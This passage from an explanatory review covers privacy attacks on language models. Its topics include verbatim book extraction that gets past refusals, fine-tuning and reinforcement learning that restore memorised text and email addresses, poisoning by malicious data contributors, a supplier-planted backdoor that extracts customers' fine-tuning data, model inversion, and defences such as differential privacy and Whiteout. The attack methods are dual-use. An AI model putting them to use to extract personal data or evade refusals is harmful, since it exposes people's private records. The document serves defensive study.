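These results are unusual. Most of the experiments extracted 10% or less of the book, and one of the thirteen books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, did not get past the first phase on any model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though, reproduced more than 94% of three other books: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which came to about 3,700 words.

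Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the best run, so the table should not be read as a safety ranking. They explicitly decline to compare the models. A low score is also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. It sometimes granted a request it had earlier refused. The 4.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4.1's refusals held against one procedure, and is weak evidence of how much of the book is in the weights.

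Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI, the maker of Grok, acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own chat application, though this may have been unrelated to the report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the percentages can't be assumed to apply to them.

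The researchers accept that there are easier ways to pirate a book. But the result matters for other documents because it shows that a deployed model can hold a very long text almost word for word, and that someone with ordinary paid access and the opening sentence can sometimes extract it. It does not show that this works for a text that appeared only once or twice in the training data. Famous novels are an extreme case because many copies and quotations of them are online.

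### Training that brings memorised text back

If alignment makes memorised text hard to reach without deleting it, more training might make it reachable again. Nasr and colleagues used this idea in a later published version of their work. They fine-tuned commercial models until the models went back to continuing text, and then extracted short memorised passages.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that the fine-tuning can look harmless. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, a task that a company selling a writing assistant might reasonably train for. They gave the models summaries of 81 other books and generated 100 continuations per excerpt. The prompts contained none of the books' text except stray phrases in the summaries, which the researchers subtracted.

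One experiment fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 unrelated authors. The fine-tuned models reproduced over 80% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average and never copied more than 26 words in a row.

The 80% needs careful reading because it counts every word that falls inside a match of at least five words in any of the 100 continuations. In the tests on unrelated authors, 76.6% of the covered words belonged to matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% to matches of over 50. Average coverage was about 49%, so passages of over 50 words made up only around 3% of a typical book. The controls for chance matches scored much lower than the fine-tuned models, so the effect is real, but the models recovered only fragments of most books. The exception was *Coraline*,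 of which GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% in passages of over 50 words.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought back almost no long passages. Practice at reproducing text the model has already seen therefore seems to restore its access to other memorised text. The base version of the open model Llama 3.1 405B reached 92% coverage of a book. Instruction tuning cut coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%, which shows that the text had remained in the weights.

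*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports the closest experiment for personal data. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it text to imitate, and developers now use it widely to improve reasoning. Zhang and Mireshghallah trained models on 1,052 short factual questions, such as the birthday of an obscure person, and rewarded outputs that contained the correct answer. None of the questions contained an email address. Before and after training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, and separately asked it to list any Enron addresses it could.

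DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced 31 of the 200 addresses verbatim (15.5%) before this training and 74 (37.0%) after it. Qwen3.5, a newer open model with 397 billion weights, went from 5.0% to 13.5%, and Qwen3 with 8 billion weights went from 0.5% to 5.0%. When asked for a list of addresses, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 50 real ones before training and 83 after, Qwen3.5 gave 5 and then 65, and Qwen3 gave 0 and then 16.

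A model can produce an employee's email address by guessing it from the name rather than recalling it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information*, a 2026 study by Luo, Chen and colleagues, raises this objection to much of the literature on personal-data leaks, where some of the results that researchers credit to memory may come from cues in the prompt. To deal with this objection, Zhang and Mireshghallah removed every address that followed a common pattern such as first name, dot, surname. They also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and the decoy addresses they had created for them never appeared. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of listed addresses that were genuine stayed at 82%, so the model was not just guessing more often.

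DeepSeek-V3.1 also declined 8.78% of requests both before and after retraining. A developer that checks only general ability and refusal rates before releasing a retrained model would therefore see nothing wrong. However, the published numbers come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which makes the attack look more effective, and the evidence covers one type of detail in one English-language archive. The Enron emails have also been public for two decades, and researchers have copied them many times.

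A hospital that fine-tunes a general-purpose model on discharge letters could make it more likely to reveal details from the pretraining data about people who were never its patients, a risk the hospital may not expect. These studies did not test medical text, and fine-tuning on machine-written stories failed to produce the effect, which suggests that it depends on the kind of fine-tuning data. But a leak test on the original model is weak evidence about the fine-tuned one, so the hospital should repeat the test after fine-tuning.

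### How sensitive the recovered text is

Nearly everything these attacks recovered was already public, partly because researchers who match output against the public web cannot confirm leaks of anything else. It is also expected, since general-purpose models learn mostly from web pages. An attacker who wants a particular person's medical history would usually do better to steal it from a clinic than to try to extract it from a chatbot's pretraining data.

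Public text can contain personal details that the people concerned would not want repeated. Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs from the repetition attack and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them, including an email signature with someone's contact details. They looked up each suspected detail in their web collection and confirmed 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information. The attacker could not choose whose details came out, so the method is better suited to harvesting contact details in bulk than to stalking one person.

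Questions about a named person are more worrying. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including judges and politicians. The model gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%.

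Consistent addresses are not necessarily correct, because a model can give the same wrong address ten times. The researchers did not report how many of these addresses were real. In their later experiments they checked birthdays against Wikipedia, but where a model gave varying or nonsensical contact details, they trained invented ones into it. The birthday result is therefore solid but not very alarming, since a politician's birthday is in an encyclopaedia. The home-address result would be alarming if confirmed. A wrong address could also cause harm, because somebody may live there.

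The harm also depends on the age and context of the data. A person can ask a website to take down a phone number, and search engines will eventually drop the page, but a model trained before the deletion may still reproduce the number. Ha and colleagues base their threat model on this situation. An old forum post can also reveal more when a model links it to a full name than it did on a page few people read.

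Information that appears rarely in the training data is less likely to be extracted. A private individual whose address appeared once is at much lower risk than a celebrity, although no outside test can confirm that a particular person is safe.

Models can leak memorized personal details even when the prompt is in a different language from the training text. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) used English web passages from the Pile that led up to an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle. The 200 tokens before each detail were translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and the models could still complete some of the details. A web search on a sample of the translations found no sign that they had been online before. Models with better multilingual ability reproduced a larger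 share of the details they had leaked in English. Paraphrasing the passage reduced leakage sharply, even when the paraphrase stayed in English. An attacker therefore needs something close to the original content, but it can be in another language.

### What each defence stops

Developers can act on the training data, on the model's behaviour or on its output, and the attacks above test all of these.

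The evidence for deduplication came from models generating text without a prompt. Nasr and colleagues ran an almost unprompted attack on ordinary and deduplicated versions of two sizes of Pythia, and found no benefit from deduplication. At 6.9 billion parameters, the deduplicated model produced about 1.31 million distinct memorised strings and the ordinary one about 1.28 million. The results for the smaller size were similarly close. Deduplication is still sensible because it removes the worst cases with little effort, but a provider that relies on it alone has not shown that its model is safe.

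A model cannot memorise personal data that was removed before training. The usual tools search for patterns such as email addresses and use language software to recognise names. Nazare and colleagues note earlier findings that such cleaning scales poorly to huge, messy web collections. Ha and colleagues found birthdays, emails and home addresses in C4, a web corpus that its makers had already filtered. Each made up less than 0.1% of the data, but C4 is 305 gigabytes. Removal is much more practical for a hospital's own letters, which are few and follow a standard layout, than for the web. Differential privacy can also be used during training, but few developers of large models have adopted it because of its cost.

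Refusal training reduces leaks in casual use, which is why ChatGPT at first looked about fifty times more private than earlier models. But every attack on an aligned model in this section got past it in some way, and Liu and colleagues' comparison of the three Llama stages shows that it left the memorized text in the model. It is reasonable to treat refusals as protection against a curious user but not a determined one.

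An output filter compares the model's text with a list of protected text before the user sees it. Google runs one on Gemini. Liu and colleagues often received an empty response with a notice that named the book and the position of the match, and they infer that Google must keep copies of these books. A similar filter for personal details would need a list of everyone's details, which would be a target for theft.

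Such filters are weak because they match only exact text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that checks text against a compact index of the training data as the model writes. In their test, the 6-billion-weight GPT-Neo reproduced text from more than 12,000 training documents without the filter and from 4 with it. This solved the problem by the usual measure, but they argue that it gives a false sense of privacy because the model can still reveal the same information in different words. For example, such a filter would block "Mrs Adler takes 5 mg of warfarin daily" but allow "Mrs Adler is on warfarin, 5 mg a day".

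The four documents that got through each appeared in the training data fewer than ten times, so the researchers had not put them in the index. Leaving out rare text keeps the index small, but it also leaves out most personal records.

Filters can catch a known string in any language, since an email address looks the same in Italian as in English. Defences inside the model may not work across languages. Nazare and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a model to forget a fact in English and then retrieved it in Spanish or Chinese. According to Ha and colleagues, rephrased questions, a little further training or compressing the weights can also undo this kind of removal, which is called unlearning.

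Their own proposal, Whiteout, overwrites the detail instead. The model's owner fine-tunes it on about ten statements that give the person a false birthday, or an address that does not exist, until the false value replaces the real one. In tests on six open models and GPT-4o mini, the protected models never gave the real detail, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Whiteout also withstood the researchers' attempts to reverse it, including further training. The open models had at most 20 billion weights, so nobody yet knows whether this works on the largest ones. The person also has to discover that a model can reveal their address, then prove who they are and give the company the correct address. Anyone with permission to fine-tune the model could also use the same method to plant a false fact about someone else.

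## Extracting private data from fine-tuned models

Most of the text that attackers recovered from commercial chatbots was already on the web. A company's secrets are more likely to be in its fine-tuning data, such as support tickets, contracts or, at the hospital, discharge letters. Nobody outside the organization has a copy of this data, so a leak reveals something new. The dataset is also small (Zhao and colleagues used only 7,340 medical records), so one letter influences the model far more in fine-tuning than one web page does in pretraining. Developers also train on the data several times, which has much the same effect as duplicating every letter.

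Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient letters and gives every doctor a login. The hospital's archive can restrict a patient's letter to the ward that treats her, but the model's weights contain no access permissions, so any user might extract what the model has memorised. Fine-tuning can also restore a model's ability to reproduce public text from pretraining, such as novels, but a leak of its own records would harm a company more.

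A record can leak even if it appears only once in the fine-tuning data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine fine-tuned two small open models on 14,500 ordinary emails from the Enron archive and 2,000 emails that contained a phone number. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights and usually reduces memorisation. They then gave each model the text before the phone number and took its most likely continuation. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. Qwen-2.5-1.5B reproduced 44.8% and 94.4%.

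These rates are much higher than Maricato's 16.6% for a larger pretrained model, even though he allowed 32 attempts per document. The higher rates may overstate the effect of fine-tuning, because some of the Enron emails may already have been in the models' pretraining data. But the attacker's position is realistic. Discharge letters follow a template, so someone with a login can often guess the words that come before a patient's phone number.

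### A booking assistant's training records

Companies often fine-tune a model to carry out a task rather than continue text. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied bots that book restaurants, trains and hotels. After each customer message, the bot writes a dialogue state, a structured list of what the customer wants. It might contain a restaurant's name, a time, the number of people and a phone number.

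Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 booking conversations. The training objective covered the dialogue states, the bot's actions and its replies, but not the customers' messages. They therefore consider those messages impossible to extract, and they attacked the states instead. Their attacker can query the bot and see its token probabilities but cannot access its weights.

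In the untargeted version, the attacker knows nothing about any customer. The researchers generated 10,000 candidate states with each of several sampling methods, ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data and kept the top 100. In the targeted version, the attacker already has part of a customer's state, perhaps from a leaked log, and asks the bot to complete it.

| Attack | Complete states that were correct | Single values that were correct |
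|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ordinary sampling, no ranking | 14% | 15% |
| Untargeted, best result with a standard ranking | 26% | 67% |
| Untargeted, best result with the researchers' own ranking | 42% | 76% |
| Targeted, best result | over 70% | 100% |

The standard ranking uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to the model. This favours stock phrases, so the researchers' own ranking discounts text that the model rates as likely in any context. In both cases, the percentages are the share of the attacker's guesses that were correct, not the share of customers whose bookings leaked.

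The test was also lenient. A state counted as correct if it matched any part of a state in the training data, so "train, Friday, two people" could pass. The correct untargeted states averaged about two details. A single value counted if it appeared anywhere in the training data, and a model that had never seen the data could guess many restaurant names and weekdays. When the researchers gave the bot the true beginning of a state, its first choice for the next value was correct only 20% to 30% of the time. The 100% therefore shows that the values were real, but not that the bot matched them to the right customers.

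Longer prompts made extraction less precise, at least up to six details, whereas Carlini and colleagues found the opposite for the Pile. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how developers split conversations into training examples. Each turn becomes an example that includes the whole state so far, so a customer's first request in a ten-turn conversation appears in ten examples and the last request appears in one. They suggest training on each conversation as one example, or designing the bot to copy values from the current conversation instead of generating them. They did not test either idea, but the second looks sensible for a hospital, because an assistant that can only copy phone numbers from the open file would not need to memorize them.

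### Membership inference as a filter

An attacker who samples 20 continuations of Mrs Adler's letter may get 20 different phone numbers. Membership inference can help rank these candidates and then decide whether the top one is credible.

Al Sahili and colleagues tested both uses on GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights. They took 1,000 passages of 100 tokens that each appear once in the Pile, prompted the model with the first half of each and sampled 20 continuations. Ranking these by plain generation probability put the true continuation first for 50.8% of the passages. Of ten more elaborate membership inference scores, the best raised this to about 51.3%, and several did worse than plain probability. The gain was just as small on other models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Generating more candidates helped more than ranking them better, but only up to about 20 candidates.

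Membership inference was more useful for rejecting wrong continuations. About half of the top-ranked continuations were wrong. A threshold on plain probability that accepts 5% of the wrong ones also accepts 37.2% of the correct ones. For 1,000 passages, this leaves about 189 correct continuations and 25 wrong ones, so the list is nearly 90% correct but omits more than half of the correct continuations. The best single score, which compares how predictable a continuation is with and without the text before it, would keep about 208 correct ones. Combining all the scores worked slightly better, but this requires a set of continuations already known to be right or wrong, which a real attacker rarely has.

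The benchmark passages are easier to extract than most text, so real attacks on pretrained models would probably produce more wrong candidates. On the fine-tuned email models, plain probability separated correct phone numbers from wrong ones better than it had on the Pile. A correct number scored higher than a wrong one about 91% of the time, and more complex scores were not consistently better.

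This is a good reason for a company to withhold token probabilities from users, but withholding them is a weak defence because an attacker can ask the same question many times and count how often each number appears in the answers. Al Sahili and colleagues also cite evidence that the records most exposed to membership inference are not necessarily the easiest to extract, so the hospital should test for both.

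### Contributors who make other people's records leak

Many companies collect fine-tuning data from customers, contractors or past chats. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tests whether one malicious contributor can make a model leak what the others contributed. The attacker knows the subject of the data but not which base model the company uses, and sees only the text of the fine-tuned model's answers.

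The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on two datasets of mathematics and coding problems. They added 100 poisoned records to 5,040 ordinary ones, about 2% of the total, and measured what share of the other contributors' questions they could recover almost word for word. For Qwen2.5-14B on one dataset, they recovered 0.04% of the questions before fine-tuning, 2.38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.44% after fine-tuning with the poisoned records. Fifty poisoned records worked about as well in several of the tests.

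The effect of poisoning varied a lot. On the other dataset, it barely changed the extraction rate for Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 1.19% to 1.28%. Poisoning was also less effective when the attacker could only chat with a hosted model and the company later trained on those conversations. However, an attacker can extract more by asking more questions, which raised the rate for one poisoned model to 19.31%. The leaked text consisted of exam-style problems, so the rates for patient letters could be quite different.

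Screening contributions did not help much. The best of three anomaly detectors found 39% of the poisoned records, and almost two-thirds of the records it flagged were clean. A language model that rated each record's quality found 4%. These results are unsurprising because the poisoned records were ordinary, on-topic questions and answers.

Training only on the answers reduced the leakage of questions, but poisoning still increased it in most configurations. Leaving customers' messages out of the training objective, as in Zhang and colleagues' booking bot, therefore does not guarantee that the messages will stay private when strangers can add training data.

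The supplier of the base model can be malicious too. In an attack that another group published in 2026, the supplier trains a backdoor into the model, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and uses it to extract the data a customer later fine-tunes the model on. When Furukawa and Oprea ran this attack for comparison, it increased near-verbatim leakage in four of eight combinations of model and dataset and reduced it in the other four. Their own attack leaked more in all eight, although authors seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. A company can reduce the risk from a malicious supplier by downloading models directly from a developer it trusts, but this doesn't protect against malicious contributors.

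*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on one particular secret, such as Mrs Adler's insurance number. The attacker knows the wording of the record up to the number but not the number itself. Training on poisoned records, which use the same wording with wrong numbers, makes those numbers improbable. The victim's own record makes the true number more probable, so it stands out sharply from similar numbers and the model memorises it.

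The researchers tested this on nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion weights, using 100 invented secrets. They counted how many secrets the finished model produced with a probability above 50%, so a single query would usually be enough.

| Attacker's position | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the training procedure but can't copy the data | 0–1% | 99–100% |
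| Can only contribute training records | 0–1% | 54–76% on six small models, 98–100% on three Llama models |
| Is one of ten organisations that train a model jointly | 0–7% | 83–100% |

The attack in the second row is the most worrying, because contributing records takes the least access. It also worked on models that read images, where poisoned training data exposed 83% to 90% of the secrets on scanned medical forms. In joint training (federated learning), each organisation keeps its records and sends only model updates, but these can also reveal data. One dishonest hospital could use this attack on the patients of the other nine. The researchers tested four checks that a coordinating server could run. Only AlignIns, which looks for updates that point in an unusual direction, excluded the attacker without also rejecting honest participants.

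All nine models kept about the same scores on general benchmarks, so ordinary quality tests would not reveal the attack. But the attacker needs around 100 poisoned records for each secret, and the researchers trained for 20 passes, compared with two or three in most of the other fine-tuning experiments here. A simple consistency check should also find a hundred records that give different insurance numbers for the same patient.

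### What differential privacy promises

Filters and consistency checks depend on knowing what the attack looks like. Differential privacy does not, because it limits how much any one record can change the trained model. In its definition, let D be the hospital's full set of letters, D′ the same set without Mrs Adler's letter, and S the set of all models from which a certain attack would recover her insurance number. If her letter was not in the training data, the attack can succeed only by guessing. The definition says that including the letter can multiply the chance of success by at most e^ε, plus the small allowance δ. For ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and for ε = 8 it is about 2,981. How much protection this gives depends on how easy the fact is to guess:

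| Chance of guessing the fact without her letter | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (a random nine-digit number) | 2.7 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (one of 100 equally likely diagnoses) | 2.7 in 100 | practically none |

These limits ignore δ. Zhao and colleagues used δ = 0.00001, which adds another 1 in 100,000, more than the 3 in a million in the table. Even so, ε = 8 protects a long random number well, but it guarantees almost no protection for a diagnosis or for whether Mrs Adler was a patient. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that her letter was in the training data can become at most 73% sure with ε = 1 and at most 99.97% sure with ε = 8.

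The guarantee also applies per record rather than per person. If Mrs Adler has eight letters in the dataset, ε = 1 per letter allows the same factor of 2,981 across all eight. A hospital therefore has to combine each patient's letters into one record or ask its supplier for a guarantee per patient.

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

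1. The software draws a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient (a correction to the weights) for each one.
2. It clips each gradient. If its length is greater than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to C, so no letter can move the weights further than any other.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
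4. It divides by the batch size, updates the weights and adds the step to a running account of the privacy spent, which gives the final ε.

The house style survives the noise because hundreds of letters pull the weights towards it, but the noise can hide Mrs Adler's phone number, which appears in only one letter. More noise gives a smaller ε but also makes useful patterns harder to learn, especially from a small dataset.

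### A secret recovered despite DP-SGD

Al Mamun and colleagues claim that their attack gets around differential privacy. They used DP-SGD to train GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on text that contained one nine-digit secret, and poisoned the training as before. The model never produced the secret as its most likely output. They then measured the model's loss (the training penalty) on a set of candidate numbers and ranked each candidate by how sharply the loss rose for similar numbers, because the loss should be much lower for a memorised number than for numbers close to it.

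| Noise multiplier σ | ε | Loss on unseen text | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | in the top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | in the top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | in the top 50 |
| 0.01 | infinite | 3.20 | in the top 5 |
| 0.001 | infinite | 1.90 | first |
| 0.0001 | infinite | 0.71 | first |

The attack identified the secret only where ε was infinite, meaning there was no privacy guarantee. With σ = 0.0001, the noise is one ten-thousandth of the largest effect a single record can have, which is too small to hide the record's contribution. That model was trained with DP-SGD but was not differentially private in any useful sense.

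The result at ε = 10 is also weaker than a place in the top 100 suggests, because the true number scored below the average of the wrong candidates. If the scores were spread evenly around their average, a below-average score could reach the top 100 only in a pool of at most about 200 candidates, where random guessing would often do as well. To get a pool that small, an attacker would already have had to rule out nearly all of the billion possible nine-digit numbers.

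No experiment of this kind could refute the mathematics, because the definition applies to every set S, including the set of models whose loss dips at Mrs Adler's number, and to every dataset D, including one full of poisoned records. For ε = 10 and a random nine-digit secret, the definition limits the chance of extracting the secret to about 2 in 100,000, plus δ.

The experiment undermines treating a model as safe because it never outputs the secret, since the loss can still reveal the secret to anyone who can query the model. Al Mamun and colleagues also have a fair point about usefulness, because on GPT-2 Small only the settings without a privacy guarantee gave a usable model. Without poisoning, the loss was 0.68 at the lowest noise level and 4.77 at ε = 10, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 51% to under 1%.

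### The cost of private training

GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, and private training works better on newer models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b on their synthetic patient records, using DP-SGD with ε = 8 and C = 1 on the LoRA weights only. The private models learned something, since they ranked above the models without fine-tuning on capability, but they ranked below most of the other trained versions. The researchers call the loss of capability substantial. They measured how well each model predicted unseen records and the last medicine on a patient's list, so it is hard to tell how many more wrong answers the loss would cause on a hospital ward.

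DP-SGD kept leakage low even for invented medicine names that appeared in 64 copies of a record, although at ε = 8 it gives no meaningful privacy guarantee for a record repeated that many times.

The less demanding alternatives mostly failed. Automatically filtering out names, phone numbers and addresses left almost as much leakage as ordinary fine-tuning, because the filter did not remove an unusual medicine, which is not a standard identifier. Goldfish, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training objective, preserved capability but leaked badly. Excluding a fixed quarter of a record in this way evidently does little to protect a secret that is only a few tokens long.

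The best balance between privacy and capability came from having another language model rewrite every record before fine-tuning, replacing rare details with plausible fictional ones. The fine-tuned models leaked much less and lost little capability. Plain paraphrasing protected less because it kept the identifying facts. However, rewriting has no formal privacy guarantee and depends on the rewriting model correctly identifying rare details. Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to grade the rewritten records. Its privacy grades closely matched the measured leakage, but records it graded as higher quality tended to produce less capable models. A hospital would therefore still have to test the fine-tuned model.

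Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better, and GPT-5.5 did best. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 as a closed model, so a hospital would have to send its original letters to an outside company to get the same result.

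## Model inversion from outputs, internal states and gradients

Even if a hospital kept every patient letter out of its fine-tuning data, private text would still pass through the assistant whenever a doctor asked about a patient. The model turns each prompt into internal states and then into next-token probabilities, and someone who obtains these numbers can try to reconstruct the prompt from them. This kind of model inversion grew out of attacks on much simpler models, starting with a model that predicted doses of warfarin, Mrs Adler's medicine.

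### From a drug dose to a patient's genes

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can fail to prevent a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Age, height and variants of two genes account for about 54% of the variation, so researchers have published formulas that predict the dose from a patient's genes and background. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone who knows a patient's dose could run such a formula in reverse to infer the patient's gene variants. They attacked a linear regression (a weighted sum of patient characteristics) trained on 2,644 patients.

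Their attacker has the formula, the patient's settled dose and some background facts, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also has statistics on how common each characteristic is and how far the formula's predictions tend to miss. The attack goes like this:

1. List every version of the patient's record that fits the known facts, including each possible gene variant.
2. Run each version through the formula to get a predicted dose.
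3. Weight each version by how common its values are and by how well its predicted dose fits the real one, given the formula's usual error.
4. Add up the weights for each gene variant and choose the variant with the highest total.

Suppose Mrs Adler takes 5 mg a day and the attacker wants to know which variant of VKORC1, one of the two genes, she has. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

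| Variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit with 5 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 50% | 6.5 mg | 0.2 | 0.10 | 37% |
| A/G | 30% | 5 mg | 0.5 | 0.15 | 56% |
| A/A | 20% | 3 mg | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7% |

The formula changes the best guess from G/G, the most common variant, to A/G. On real patients, the attack identified the correct variant in up to 58% of cases, compared with 36% for guesses made without the formula. A model trained specifically to predict the variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate.

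Most of this gain came from a relationship between genes and dose that the formula captures and that holds for everyone, so the attack was only about 4 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Removing Mrs Adler's record from the training data would therefore hardly protect her. Differential privacy with an ε of 1 or less stopped the attack, but in simulated clinical trials, formulas with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death or other serious harm by up to 26% compared with the standard fixed starting dose.

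### Faces from confidence scores

Trying every value works for a gene with three variants but not for a photograph with about 10,300 pixels. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the list with a search. They attacked face-recognition models that return a confidence score for each person they can recognise. The search looks for the image x that gets the highest score for a chosen name:

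x* = arg max P(name | x)

The software starts with an initial image and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. It then adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the score, and repeats both steps until the score stops rising. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in ordinary training, which adjusts them to fit the examples. The search took as little as 1.4 seconds on simple models and 10 to 20 minutes on more complex ones.

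To test the results, the researchers asked online workers to use the reconstructed image to pick the right person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, the workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled were right almost 95% of the time. They did worse on the other two models, but still much better than chance. Fredrikson and colleagues describe an attacker who has only a name and access to a service that returns scores. But Wen and colleagues point out that computing the search steps this way requires access to the model's weights.

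The reconstructed image is the input the model is most confident about, and it need not resemble any particular training photograph. It looked like a real person because each class in a face recogniser is one person. If a classifier had learned the class "diabetic" from thousands of patients, the same search would produce a typical diabetic profile, which might not match any one patient. The result also depends on the starting image, because the search stops at the nearest peak in the model's confidence.

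Later attacks produce sharper faces, but the sharpness can be misleading. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) introduced the generative model-inversion attack, which trains an image generator on photographs of other people and then searches only among the images this generator can produce. The result looks like a real face even if the target model leaks little, because some of the detail comes from those photographs. A reconstruction is good evidence of a leak if it resembles the target person more than it resembles other people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

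The 2015 experiments on lifestyle surveys show a clearer leak of individual records. The researchers attacked decision trees, models that classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a service where users could publish them. The 2014 method would have wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a known survey participant had watched pornography in the past year. The published trees also gave the number of training respondents behind each branch. An attack that used these counts produced no false positives on two trees when the target was known to be in the training data, but was much less precise for other people.

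### Reading a hidden prompt from probabilities

With a language model, the unknown input is a prompt, which in the hospital could contain the chunks that the software retrieved from Mrs Adler's letters. If a doctor asks a yes-or-no question, the visible answer may be a single word, but the model also computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 numbers. A letter about warfarin might slightly raise the probability of "bleeding" or "clinic" even if the model answers "No".

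In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced the task of recovering a prompt from a language model's output without access to its weights, according to *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025). In the 2023 method, the attacker sends the target model many known prompts, records the output probabilities and trains a second model, the inverter, to turn probabilities into prompts. The attacker can then give the inverter the probabilities from a prompt they have never seen.

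How well inversion works depends heavily on the kind of prompt. When Skapars and colleagues trained an inverter on random strings of tokens, it exactly recovered 3.9% of new strings from the probabilities for one output token, and 0.5% from the model's text alone. Random strings are hard to recover because the inverter cannot use its knowledge of ordinary language to fill gaps. Nazir and colleagues improved the inverter's design in 2025 and achieved 2 to 3.5 times the exact recovery rate in some cases, but their method needs the probabilities for a series of output tokens.

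Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, tested more realistic prompts by attacking language models that predict whether someone will like a film. The hidden prompt contains the user's viewing history, age and gender, and the researchers assumed an attacker could intercept the probabilities the model returned. They trained an inverter on 1.5 million synthetic prompts built from public film ratings. In the best case, it recovered 65% of the film titles and got both age and gender right for 87% of users. On a second recommender, both figures were about 50%.

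An inverter trained on a million general instructions recovered almost no titles and no correct profiles. For the successful inverter, 96% of the film titles in the test also appeared in its training prompts. For books the overlap was 83%, and it recovered at most 35% of the titles. It almost never recovered titles longer than 20 tokens, and its results worsened as prompts grew longer. The method therefore seems better at recovering items it saw in training than arbitrary text. In a hospital, medicine names and common diagnoses would be the most exposed, since an attacker could list them in advance, while a phone number should be much harder to recover.

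### Searching for the prompt with the model's weights

An attacker who has the weights can search for the prompt directly, without an inverter, much as the 2015 attack searched for a face. This is harder with text because a token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. Skapars and colleagues therefore represent each position in the prompt as a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and adjust the blends until the model's probabilities approach the observed ones. They regularly pick the strongest token at each position and check whether that prompt reproduces the observed probabilities.

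They tested it on 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens, with the full probabilities for one output token. On TinyStories, a small model that writes children's stories, the software recovered 79.5% of inputs exactly, against 19.7% for the best earlier method. The average hides how quickly the attack fails as inputs get longer. The columns for 3 to 10 tokens give the share recovered at that length:

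| Model | Weights | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens | Average, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% | 79.5% |
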